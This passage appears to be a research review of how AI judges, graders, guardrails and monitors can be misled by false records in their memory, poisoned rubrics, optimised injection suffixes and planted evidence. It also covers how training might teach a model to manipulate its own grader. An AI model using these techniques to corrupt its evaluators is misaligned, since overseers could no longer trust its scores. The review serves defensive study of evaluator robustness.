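Some content moderation systems depend on stored labels more heavily than DeepSeek did. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta classifier that searches a library of examples for the two safe and two unsafe ones most similar to a new prompt before labeling it. The team can respond to a new kind of harmful prompt within hours by adding examples to the library, whereas retraining a model would take days or weeks.

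To check that the classifier followed its library, they reversed every label in it and removed the written explanations. The classifier changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on 99.5% of the safe prompts, but changed its verdict on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying Llama 3 model. The same base model, trained without a library, separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly. Training a classifier to follow retrieved examples can evidently make it follow false ones, even on prompts it could have classified correctly without them. However, reversing an entire library is an extreme test, and the paper doesn't report what a few false labels would do.

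*Case as Judge* (2026) goes further and bases the verdict on past cases alone. Its system retrieves 16 similar cases, treats their labels as votes, and applies a threshold, with no model to weigh the cases against a written policy. It had higher precision and recall than both *Class-RAG* and the safety classifier Llama Guard in all five content categories tested. But a system like this has no other check on the verdict if the stored labels are wrong.

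A judge's fixed examples can have a similar effect. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small Llama model accept or reject answers to questions about videos, and varied the verdicts on the four examples in its prompt. On one benchmark, human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 55% to 56% when two examples were acceptances, and 86% when three were. With three rejections it accepted 58%, so it didn't become stricter. The pattern was the same on a second benchmark, where three acceptances put the judge about 20 points above the human rate.

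Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards accepting, so extra acceptances reinforced that tendency while extra rejections had to overcome it. The evidence comes from only one judge and one set of examples for each imbalance, and the set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types. This judge was easier to push towards leniency, whereas Meta's classifier was easier to push towards strictness, although both used Llama models of about the same size. An operator can't assume that false precedents will mainly cause errors in the safer direction.

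### Irrelevant documents and safety classifiers

Retrieved material can change a verdict even if it contains no past decisions. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as guardrails on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages retrieved for each request. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding retrieved documents to a model's prompt.) When the guardrails checked requests, the passages changed an average of 10.9% of verdicts, with a range of 3% to 24% across the five models. The average was 8.4% when they checked a model's replies.

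On the harmful requests, 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. On a separate set of harmless requests that guardrails often block by mistake, only 33% did, and most were improvements. Both results fit a general shift towards "safe" verdicts. She and colleagues suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or default to "safe" when the extra material makes them uncertain.

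Five random Wikipedia passages also changed the guardrails' verdicts. On requests, they changed fewer verdicts than relevant passages did for three of the five models, and more for the other two. On replies, they changed slightly fewer for four of the five. Using ten passages instead of one added little to the effect.

Neither remedy tested solved the problem. Having the largest model reason for longer reduced verdict changes by 0.5 points for requests and 1.5 for replies. Telling the models to disregard the retrieved documents made changes less common for three of the five when they checked requests, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

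Much longer contexts do more harm. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful texts in neutral Wikipedia material and tested 15 safety classifiers, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of harmful texts the classifiers caught fell by 50 points on average. It fell by only 18 points when the added text was copies of the harmful text. Most of the loss therefore came from the harmful text making up less of the total. The same could happen to an evaluator whose retrieved records are much longer than the case it is judging.

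A guardrail may use memory more accurately if its training includes it. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to allow an agent's action, refuse it or ask the user, with notes about the user's preferences in some of the training examples. On test cases that included such notes, the model scored 88%, compared with 74% for a version trained without any. On a smaller set of 100 cases that depended on the notes, adding irrelevant ones lowered accuracy only from 87% to 86%. Contradictory or outdated notes lowered it to 81%, although the researchers had to relabel some of those cases because the evidence had changed. The paper doesn't report how many individual verdicts changed, and accuracy would miss changes that cancelled out.

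## Whether memory poisoning carries over to judges, graders and monitors

In the precedent experiments, researchers put the false records in the store themselves. An AI system under evaluation can't do that, so its output would have to get a false record into the evaluator's memory just by being evaluated, and that record would then have to change a later verdict. For this to happen, the second, third and fourth premises must all hold. The closest thing to a test of all three together comes from work on guardrails.

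### A guardrail with false records in its memory

*Membrane* describes a guardrail that checks requests before a model answers them. Its memory pairs each attack pattern with a harmless counterpart. The guardrail learns from feedback on whether it correctly handled a harmful request and a similar harmless one, and a simple program rejects duplicates and badly formed records. For each new request, the system retrieves the most similar records, a critic model discards any that don't apply, and the guard decides with the rest in its context.

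To test poisoning, the researchers built a clean memory from 160 requests and then added false records at rates of 10% and 20%. Some records described harmless requests as harmful so that the guardrail would refuse more of them, and others described harmful requests as harmless so that it would allow them. One attacker controlled the feedback, so its false records had to go through the normal learning process. A stronger attacker wrote records directly into the memory. All figures in the table are percentages. Each of the last two columns shows one type of error, measured with the false records designed to cause it.

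| Attacker | Rate of false records | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.8 | 2.1 |
| Controls the feedback | 10 | 10.8 | 2.1 |
| Controls the feedback | 20 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Writes to the store | 10 | 22.1 | 1.2 |
| Writes to the store | 20 | 32.1 | 2.1 |

The attacker who wrote to the memory store clearly changed later verdicts, raising refusals by 21 percentage points. The attacker who controlled the feedback raised them by at most 4.6 points, which could be chance. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 240 requests of each kind, and even with a clean memory, the refusal rate was 10.8% in one half of the experiment and 5.0% in the other.

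Even the weaker attacker had more power than someone who can only write requests, because it controlled the feedback and the researchers suspended the guard's normal protection during the attack. In the paper's tests on live streams, a separate reviewer model supplied the feedback, so the writer of a request would also have had to mislead that model.

Neither attacker made the guardrail noticeably more lenient. The researchers attribute this to the guardrail receiving its records as background rather than as binding decisions. The choice of requests may also have contributed, because most of the harmful ones were probably clear cases. With a clean memory, the guardrail let through only 2.1% of them, compared with an average of 9.1% in the main experiments. In the refund experiments, verdicts on clear cases also hardly changed.

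False records turned up in 2.3% to 9.2% of retrievals, and the critic discarded 33% to 44% of those. Refusals rose by 21 points, and a false record can cause a refusal only if the system retrieves it, so the 2.3% to 9.2% range can't be the share of requests affected. It may be the share of individual records retrieved, in which case a larger share of requests had at least one false record in context.

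The live streams show that ordinary traffic can change this guardrail's verdicts a great deal. The researchers gave it a memory built from five kinds of attack and then sent it a sixth, letting it learn from each request only after deciding on it. On one set of agent tasks, it allowed 73.9% of harmful requests with a frozen memory and 34.5% by the end of a stream with learning switched on. It refused 5.1% of harmless requests with the frozen memory and 17.0% with learning. The changes were mostly for the better, but it is still an open question how far someone who only writes requests could steer that learning.

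### A monitor that stores its own verdicts

A memory can also fill with false records without an attack. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, tested a monitor that decides whether to allow, question or block an agent's actions. Some dangerous actions contain a telltale command, but others look exactly like harmless ones. For example, an agent might read a stored password to steal it or to fix a fault. In these ambiguous cases, the monitor retrieves its own past verdicts as precedents.

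On 98 such actions, it was 70% accurate without precedents and 72% accurate with its own stored verdicts, about 30% of which were wrong. Accuracy was 79% when all the stored verdicts were correct, and 84% when the store held only verdicts on which two models agreed, 97% of which were correct. Chance probably explains part of the gap between 79% and 84%, since a store with a few errors shouldn't beat one with none. Yang reports that the unchecked store poisoned one category of action, where accuracy fell from 81% to 78%. Those percentages fit a category of 27 actions, so the drop is probably one additional wrong verdict.

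Copying the verdict from the most similar past action was right only about 58% of the time, because harmful and harmless actions were often nearly identical. An agent could exploit this without planting a false record, by getting a harmless action approved and then submitting a harmful one that looks the same. Yang's monitor reduces this risk by reasoning about each new action instead of copying the old verdict.

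Guardrails that retrain on the traffic they screen, like the one Ming and colleagues describe, are exposed to the same risk, but more slowly. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) covers two other guardrails that are trained repeatedly, one on attack strategies that its training system evolves and the other on tasks built from newly discovered threats. Both improved on their benchmarks, but the survey points out that these gains don't show whether their training examples were safe.

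### The missing test for judges and graders

Researchers do not appear to have run a comparable test on a judge or grader, in which text from one judged output enters the evaluator's memory and they then measure a later verdict. They seem to have shown these steps only in parts. Research on critics, verifiers or reward models may contain a complete test under another name.

*MemGuard* (2026) is a related study, but it shows an evaluator's mistakes corrupting an agent's memory rather than an agent's output corrupting an evaluator's memory. In the study, a verifier helps decide which of an agent's experiences to keep. The researchers traced 22 bad memories that the verifier had wrongly accepted and that stayed in use. Agents later retrieved 18 of them, 12 influenced an action, and six were associated with a failed task.

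Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined 863 works on the security of judges and selected 45 for detailed review. They define a judge's result as

R = P(X, C)

where X is the material to be judged and C is the context, which can include instructions, examples and the history of the interaction. The definition therefore has room for attacks through evaluator state. Their selection rules may have excluded recent work on such attacks, since they accepted a preprint only if one of its authors had more than 5,000 citations.

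### Evaluators compared with task agents

A judge normally reads every answer it scores, so an attacker who writes one can count on the judge seeing it, whereas an agent that books travel may never open the email containing malicious text. The attacker may also write later cases for the judge, and can make them resemble a record planted in its memory or repeat a phrase that retrieves that record.

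A false record may also need less influence to succeed with a judge than with an agent. With an agent, it usually has to produce one particular action, such as a payment to the wrong account. A judge often has only two verdicts to choose from, and near the pass mark, a small change in score is enough to flip the verdict. In the anchoring experiment, for example, Gemma's very small drop in score noticeably reduced its acceptances. The weaker of the two notes that Brown and colleagues tested still overturned between 7% and 14% of each judge's correct verdicts.

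One record can affect many candidates if they share an evaluator. That doesn't always help the person who planted it. A note that uncited figures are acceptable helps every essay reach a pass mark, but in a ranking it also raises rivals' scores. To gain in a ranking, whoever plants the record needs one that favours something rivals' work lacks, such as a distinctive style.

Most judges have no lasting memory to poison. Those that do may use a memory store that people have curated, as AgentAuditor does. Judges also tend to have fewer tools than agents, which rules out attacks that need a browser, like the one in *Zombie Agents*.

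A fixed rubric also gives some protection, because the evaluator reads the operator's criteria alongside any false record. But it isn't a complete safeguard, as the false approvals in the Steam refund case showed.

Evaluators' memory seems harder to write to than task agents' memory, but evaluators are not clearly harder to mislead once a false record is in place. The gap between the two attackers in *Membrane* is consistent with this. Success rates for agents can't simply be applied to evaluators, whose rates could be higher or lower, and Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues think the best-known rates come from largely idealised settings.

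### Attacks within a single episode

Attacks that fool a judge once are much better documented. In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) had two small models choose the better of two answers, one of which contained added text. They tried several kinds of text, including a suffix optimised by a program that repeatedly swapped individual tokens to make the judge more likely to pick the answer containing it. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the verdict switched to the answer with the added text.

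| Added text | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Optimised suffix, tokens shuffled | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Plain request to choose this answer | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Suffix optimised to win praise in the judge's explanation | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| JudgeDeceiver, an earlier attack | 22.8 | 24.1 |
| Suffix optimised to change the verdict | 31.2 | 32.4 |

These are small, old models, and the optimisation needs access to the probabilities the judge assigns to its possible outputs. The most relevant result for memory is that the suffix hardly worked when its tokens were shuffled, so a suffix like this would probably stop working if a judge summarised it in its notes.

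A false claim in ordinary language could survive a summary much more easily. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) added such claims to the wrong answer in 300 comparisons and told every judge to ignore claims about grading. One was a note saying the answer had already been verified. It reversed 24% to 33% of the correct verdicts from Kev-4B, a small model built for quick decisions, and 77.3% of those from Qwen3.5-4B, a judge of the same size that generates text. The paper treats this as a weakness of small judges in general.

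Larger judges can be misled too. In a separate test, fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every text-generating judge, including Claude Opus with extended reasoning. A judge that accepted a fake citation and recorded it as a reliable source could repeat the mistake in later cases, but the judges in this test had no memory between cases.

### Rubrics that pass their tests

A judge that revises its own instructions could turn one bad lesson into a general rule. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, tested how much harm a rewritten rubric can do while still passing the operator's usual checks. Their judge compares two answers using a rubric, and the operator checks the judge's accuracy on a benchmark before using it on a different target task.

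The attack works as follows:

1. A model called the refiner receives the rubric and a set of cases that the judge supposedly got wrong.
2. The benchmark cases in this set are real mistakes. The target cases are ones that the judge got right, with their labels reversed.
3. The refiner, which has no information about the reversed labels, rewrites the rubric to correct all the apparent mistakes.
4. After repeated rounds, the attacker discards any rubric that scores below the original on a benchmark sample, and picks the one with the lowest accuracy on a target sample.

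The table gives Qwen3-14B's percentage accuracy on cases that neither the refiner nor the attacker had seen. The first two rows cover helpfulness and the last two cover harmlessness.

| Benchmark and target | Benchmark: original rubric | Edited | Target: original rubric | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | 72.8 | 73.2 | 61.9 | 52.4 |
| Ultra-Creative | 72.8 | 72.1 | 59.1 | 54.5 |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | 68.6 | 70.6 | 82.6 | 54.7 |
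| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 67.4 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 62.7 |

In the worst case, target accuracy fell by 27.9 points, to not much better than chance, while benchmark accuracy rose. Ordinary rewriting based only on benchmark mistakes raised accuracy on the same target by 2.4 points, so rewriting alone didn't cause the drop. Two language models preferred the edited rubrics to the originals in blind comparisons, and human judges also favoured them. One edited harmlessness rubric treated not engaging as the safest response, which led the judge to prefer refusals even when the question was harmless.

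The rubric written for Qwen also lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the same target, from 73.1% to 54.3%. A majority vote of three judges reduced the losses across the four pairs by only 0.1 to 3.7 points. Requiring the edited rubric to pass a second benchmark reduced three of the losses but left the 27.9-point loss unchanged. Models trained on the corrupted judge's preferences also did worse than models trained on the original judge's, winning about 40% of comparisons on the target tasks.

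These results show what bad instructions can do once a judge has them, but not that an answer under evaluation could cause such instructions to be written, because the attacker controlled the refiner's feedback and had labelled samples from both tasks. Jwa and colleagues' judge may be exposed in a different way. It writes feedback on its own verdicts without knowing which are right, so an answer that fools it could have much the same effect as one of the reversed labels.

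### Poisoned fact-checkers

Automated fact-checkers store evidence instead of past verdicts, but attackers can exploit these stores in a similar way. In *Fact2Fiction*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked two systems, DEFAME and InFact, that break a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each and combine the answers. Splitting up the claim normally gives some protection, since false evidence about the whole claim may not answer any of the smaller questions.

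The attacker therefore copies the method. It submits a claim, reads the system's verdict and explanation, and breaks the claim into up to ten questions of its own. For each one it plans a false answer that contradicts the explanation. If it can plant m false documents in total, it assigns question k roughly

mₖ = m · wₖ / Σ w

of them, where wₖ is the importance of the question to the system's explanation. Each document begins with a likely search query, so that the system is more likely to retrieve it.

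In one example, a system had rejected the claim that a New Zealand food bill banned gardening, because the bill left personal gardening unrestricted. A simple attack would assert that the bill restricted gardening. The targeted version instead directly contradicts the system's reason by claiming that strict registration rules for sharing and trading food would severely limit growing it at home.

When false documents made up 1% of the evidence, the attack reversed the verdict in 42.4% of cases on DEFAME and 46.0% on InFact. Using the systems' explanations of their verdicts improved the success rate by up to 12.4%, which suggests that a judge that explains its verdicts may help an attacker choose what to plant. The researchers added the documents directly to the evidence stores, but argued that real attackers could post them on websites that fact-checkers search. Each claim had its own collection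 of evidence, so the experiment didn't test whether documents planted for one claim would affect another.

### Planted recommendations

Some companies have already tried to plant favourable records about themselves in the memory of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic, in fields including health, finance and law. The prompts were typically behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a ready-made request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free software for adding such buttons is available online.

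An assistant that compares suppliers does much the same job as an evaluator. Here, one of the suppliers has already tried to write to the assistant's memory and stands to gain from what that memory records.

Microsoft counted attempts at memory poisoning but didn't measure whether any recommendation changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and several behaviours previously reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked. The planted text also arrived as the user's own request, which an assistant has more reason to obey than a sentence in a document it is reviewing. Someone who submits an essay or answer for grading normally can't write the operator's messages to the judge.

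### The four stages in two kinds of judge

Whether a false record affects a verdict depends on how the evaluator handles its memory. An attacker can easily get content into the judge that rewrites its own instructions, because that judge has the answers in its context when it writes feedback. The selective version does this for only some cases.

The feedback then has to survive repeated rewriting. The judge merges it with feedback on three other cases and rewrites the result after every later batch of four cases. If each rewrite had a 90% chance of keeping a particular tip (an invented figure), the tip would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of still being there after 20 rewrites, or 80 cases. Rewriting also stopped many of the attacks on agents when those attacks weren't designed to survive it.

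Once a tip survives, little else stops it from affecting verdicts. The judge reads its instructions for every case, although it may leave an irrelevant tip out of the prompt it writes for that case. It also has reason to follow the tip, because the tip now looks like part of its own standard. In this kind of judge, a false record is therefore most likely to fail at the survival stage. A bad tip is most dangerous when it sounds like good general advice, because the judge then has good reason to keep it. The rubrics that Ding and colleagues produced show that such advice can do serious damage.

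Whether memory poisoning carries over to a judge that retrieves past cases depends on who adds the cases. If people label them and nobody adds more during use, as with AgentAuditor, an attacker most likely can't get a false record stored. If the judge stores its own verdicts, an attacker can plant a false precedent by fooling the judge once. The false precedent then doesn't have to survive much rewriting, because a store of cases can keep each one largely intact.

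Retrieval is then the most likely place for it to fail, since it has to be among the few stored cases closest to the new one. That is why false records in the refund experiments did more damage when they were the ones the search ranked highest. But a stored record gets many chances. If each later case has a probability q of retrieving it, the probability that at least one of n cases does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

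If a bad memory has an independent 2% chance of being retrieved in each case, it has an 87% chance of being retrieved at least once in 100 cases. That may be why agents in *MemGuard* eventually retrieved 18 of the 22 bad memories.

An attacker who wants a particular verdict gains little from a planted record that is retrieved for an unrelated case. A false precedent had little effect on refund decisions unless it closely resembled the new request, and it worked best when the request was borderline. An outsider who plants one record has to hope that such a case comes along, but a model whose outputs all go to the same grader can produce one itself.

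## Whether optimisation finds the channel and whether the bias compounds

Suppose a model in training writes thousands of essays for a grader that keeps notes, and a few happen to prompt the grader to write notes that raise later marks. If training then makes such essays more common, the fifth premise holds, even if the model has no information about the notes.

Training can reinforce leaving a helpful note only if the essay that left it gets credit for the later marks. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't pass credit that far, because it rewards each answer with that answer's own score. Common methods compare several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. The essay that left the note gets no extra reward for it. If the note raises the scores of all later answers equally, it doesn't even change which of them score above average.

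### Training on linked episodes

Some newer methods do pass credit between episodes. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let an agent attempt the same task up to three times in a row, with its earlier attempts and its written reflections on them in the context. An action in attempt n earns

Gₙ = gₙ + γgₙ₊₁ + γ²gₙ₊₂ + …

where gₙ is the reward from the rest of that attempt, the other terms are the rewards from later attempts, and γ sets how much the later ones count. With γ = 0, only gₙ is left, as in standard training. Jiang and colleagues used γ = 0.6.

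The same formula applies to a grader that takes notes. Suppose an answer loses 0.1 marks because it spends space on something the grader will write down, and the note then adds 0.2 marks to each of the next two answers (the numbers are invented). With γ = 0.6, the answer is worth −0.1 + 0.12 + 0.072 = 0.092 more than an ordinary one, so training would reinforce it, whereas with γ = 0 it is worth 0.1 less and training would discourage it.

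Compared with standard training, the linked version raised a small model's success rate by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated web shop. It also trained the reflections directly, using the reward from the next attempt. So training can teach a model to write text in one episode that improves its results in a later one. But the memory belonged to the agent, and nothing the agent wrote could change how the researchers measured success.

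Developers have good reason to want this kind of credit for an agent's own memory. *Memory-R2* (2026) points out that the quality of a memory edit only shows in later tasks. *MemQ* (2026) describes a method that passes credit from a later task back to the memories that contributed to it, and then to the older memories behind those. If a model's outputs also wrote to its grader's memory, a training method that credited outputs for later rewards could reinforce those writes too. Long sequences make such credit harder to assign. *Connect the Dots* (2026) criticises an earlier method that adds up the reward over a sequence of episodes, because such coarse credit limits how long the sequences can be.

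### Selection over longer periods

Rewarding each episode separately may not be enough to prevent the problem. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. The table gives the learner's reward.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
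|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point, much like leaving a helpful note when doing so lowers one's own mark. A learner averages −0.5 points per round if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates.

Learners trained only on the current round's reward nearly always learned to defect, as the researchers intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners then often cooperated, especially in large populations, although the reward was the same. A learner that happened to cooperate had made its own later rounds easier, so it was more likely to be copied. Developers select in a similar way if they train several versions of a model, each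 with its own note-taking grader, and keep the version with the highest final scores.

With a shared grader, the version that left a helpful note would gain less of an advantage in selection, because its rivals would benefit too. Context swapping, the remedy proposed by Krueger and colleagues, uses the same principle. It moves learners between copies of the environment, so the benefit of a cooperative move goes to whichever learner comes next. This reduced cooperation to near the ordinary level, though it still reached 20% in some tests with small populations and very frequent selection. Context swapping didn't work well in a simulation of news recommendation.

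They found that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs when it was set to value only the current round. This result doesn't depend on selection or on credit from later rounds. A learner that has mostly cooperated mostly receives the rewards that follow cooperation, so it overestimates the value of cooperating.

Training could also strengthen a grader's bias without assigning credit across episodes. Suppose the grader's notes have come to favour long introductions, and essays with long introductions tend to produce more notes of that kind. Each such essay gets a higher mark in its own episode, so standard training reinforces long introductions, which then strengthen the bias. But the bias has to exist before training can build on it.

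Selection has damaged an evaluator by accident in at least one case. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the prompt of a judge of code quality and kept whichever version came closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 every time. That happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the empty rubric. Only a human audit caught the change. However, the change came from tuning the judge, not from an answer under evaluation.

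### When the reward function changes

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They start from a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a task, which consists of states S, actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, and a reward function R. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds a set Θ of ways of evaluating what happens:

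(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

In their setting, θ is the condition of a person's mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The second line matters most because it lets an action change θ as well as the state of the world.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so showing him the first one earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one earns +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximises the total of Bob's reactions, each scored when it happens, will convert him. The original Bob would never want the system to do this, while the converted Bob always would. Since no behaviour is best by both standards, the mathematics can't determine which standard is right.

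Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | What evaluates each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's current preferences | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The preferences the person ends up with | Earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The preferences the person started with | Later changes of mind don't count |
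| Natural shifts | The preferences the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the person improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, with no influence on them allowed | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic reward | Current preferences, one step at a time | Influence that works at once still pays |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
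| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible set, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Sometimes only doing nothing qualifies |

The framework applies to AI evaluators only by analogy, with the evaluator state m in place of θ. The analogy is useful because a model trained against a stateful grader is maximising real-time reward, where the grader marks each answer according to its state at that point. Operators usually want something closer to privileged reward, with the written rubric as the standard. They can often say which grader state should count, whereas nobody has an obvious right to choose between two versions of Bob.

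Carroll and colleagues also analyse a simple case with two sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. They prove that if the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, maximising real-time reward over a long enough period always favours making the change.

Shorter horizons can remove that incentive but may create others. A recommender that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Likewise, an answer that fools a grader gets its reward at once, even if the false note it leaves makes later marks worse for everyone.

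### A small model of the feedback

Whether a bias fades or grows depends on how strongly the evaluated model responds to it. Let bₜ be the bias in the grader's state at episode t, and let xₜ be how much the model exploits that bias. A share a of the bias survives each episode, each unit of exploitation writes c units of new bias, and the model exploits g units for every unit of bias:

bₜ₊₁ = abₜ + cxₜ, with xₜ = gbₜ

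bₜ₊₁ = (a + cg)bₜ

The bias fades if a + cg is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The table starts from a bias of 1, with a = 0.8 and c = 0.1. These values are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| Response to bias | a + cg | After 5 episodes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| g = 3 | 1.1 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 |

The grader is the same in both rows and loses a fifth of its bias each episode, so the growth comes entirely from the model's stronger response. The bias grows once g exceeds (1 − a)/c = 2. If the model takes an extra episode to respond, this threshold stays the same, but with g = 3 the bias eventually grows by about 8% per episode instead of 10%.

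Real scores have a maximum, so growth would eventually level off. The bias also levels off if the model never adapts. With exploitation fixed at x, the bias settles at cx/(1 − a), or half of x with these values. Temkit's finding that 5 turns of history had about the same effect as 50 looks more like levelling off than growth, but those histories were written in advance, so they couldn't respond to the judge.

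### Experiments in which the evaluator's state changed

No experiment appears to have trained a model against a grader with lasting memory and tested whether the model learns to write to that memory. The closest study, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), involved no training. It used one model as both the writer and the judge of college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and gave feedback, and the writer revised it. Both the judge and the writer could see one or three earlier rounds. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 23 essays and collected three human ratings for each version.

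With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores. In the last round the human scores fell, while the judge's stayed high. Scores from a copy of the judge that saw only the current essay stayed close to the human ones. The two judges differed only in the history they saw, which contained the essays under evaluation, so the gap between their scores is a carry-over effect. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were less inflated.

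The history alone doesn't explain the inflation, however. When the writer and judge saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the humans' was no longer statistically significant, even if one of them saw more than before. When both saw the same history, the gap appeared with a single earlier round and widened with three. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model given the same context in both roles makes the same mistakes in both. With so few essays, the study could also have missed a modest gap when the histories differed.

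This experiment has most of the parts of the loop, because the writer revised the essays in response to the judge and the revisions went into the judge's context. But the judge's scores levelled off within five rounds, and nothing carried over from one essay to the next. No one appears to have directly replicated the experiment with newer models. The nearest later work is the anchoring study by Kapetanovic and colleagues. In that study, a failing score from an earlier round usually lowered the next one, but no writer was revising the texts in response.

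An evaluator's scores can rise without any change in its state. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports on a model trained to satisfy a judge that had no answer key. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge passed rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while accuracy stayed the same. A different judge also passed more of the wrong answers from two of those runs, which suggests that the model had learned to fool the judge by changing its answers, without corrupting the judge in the sense used here.

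Developers sometimes train a judge alongside the model it scores. This creates a similar loop, except that the judge's weights change instead of its notes. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge trained this way improved with every round on a separate benchmark, from 92.6% to 94.0% accuracy. But in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), a coding model was trained together with its reward, and its score on a separate coding benchmark was falling when its training pass rate peaked at 70%.

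The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that updating the evaluator keeps it from going out of date, but the evaluator and the model may still converge on a new form of cheating. Rubrics that evolve carry a version of this risk. So does *EvoLM* (2026), where a model learns to write rubrics from comparisons of the evaluated model's own answers while the judge's weights stay fixed.

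### Experiments in which only the evaluated agents changed

An evaluator's bias can also outlast a single verdict by getting into the memory of the agents it evaluates. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had an agent write four answers to each question and stored the one that a biased evaluator scored highest. Another agent then answered new questions using the stored answers as examples. Liu compared its behaviour with that of an agent whose memory came from an unbiased evaluator. The evaluator stayed the same throughout.

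When the evaluator preferred long answers, the preference spread to later agents running on DeepSeek V4-Chat. The distance between the two agents' results was 13.18, with a 95% interval of 9.05 to 21.10. Summarising the memories reduced the distance to 2.03. The unit is unclear, because the paper defines evaluators' scores as lying between 0 and 1, and such scores can't differ by 13.

The distance was 0.00 for two stronger models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu ran the Claude test only once. A preference for answers that cite authorities also gave 0.00 in all 15 controlled runs. The abstract still lists 11.45 for this preference, from a single earlier run that Liu couldn't replicate.

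These zeros are weaker evidence of immunity than they seem. Liu notes that in some of the authority runs, the candidate answers scored about the same regardless of how many authorities they cited. The biased evaluator may therefore have picked mostly the same answers as the unbiased one, leaving little bias to spread. An exact zero is also surprising for the stronger models, since different examples in the context usually change at least some answers.

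Agents can become less safe as their memory fills up, even with no biased evaluator and no attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested office assistants with eight kinds of memory. A violation might be an assistant at a medical practice using one diabetic patient's records in its reply to another. On a real archive of company emails, violations built up over time both with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive. To separate the effect of memory from that of the emails, the researchers saved copies of the memory at different points and tested the assistant with each copy on the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the assistant without memory handled the same request safely.

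The violation rate generally rose as the memory grew, reaching 30% to 50% in simulated offices for designs that searched widely through old records. It stayed around 10% to 20% for a memory that favoured recent records. Shuffling past interactions didn't remove the rise, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. The tests included requests chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

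Al-Tawaha and colleagues didn't save the test requests or replies to memory, so the rise came from accumulation rather than feedback. They tested agents, but the method would also suit an evaluator such as a grader. An operator could save the grader's notes every week and have it mark the same set of essays with each saved version, which would separate changes in the grader from changes in the students.

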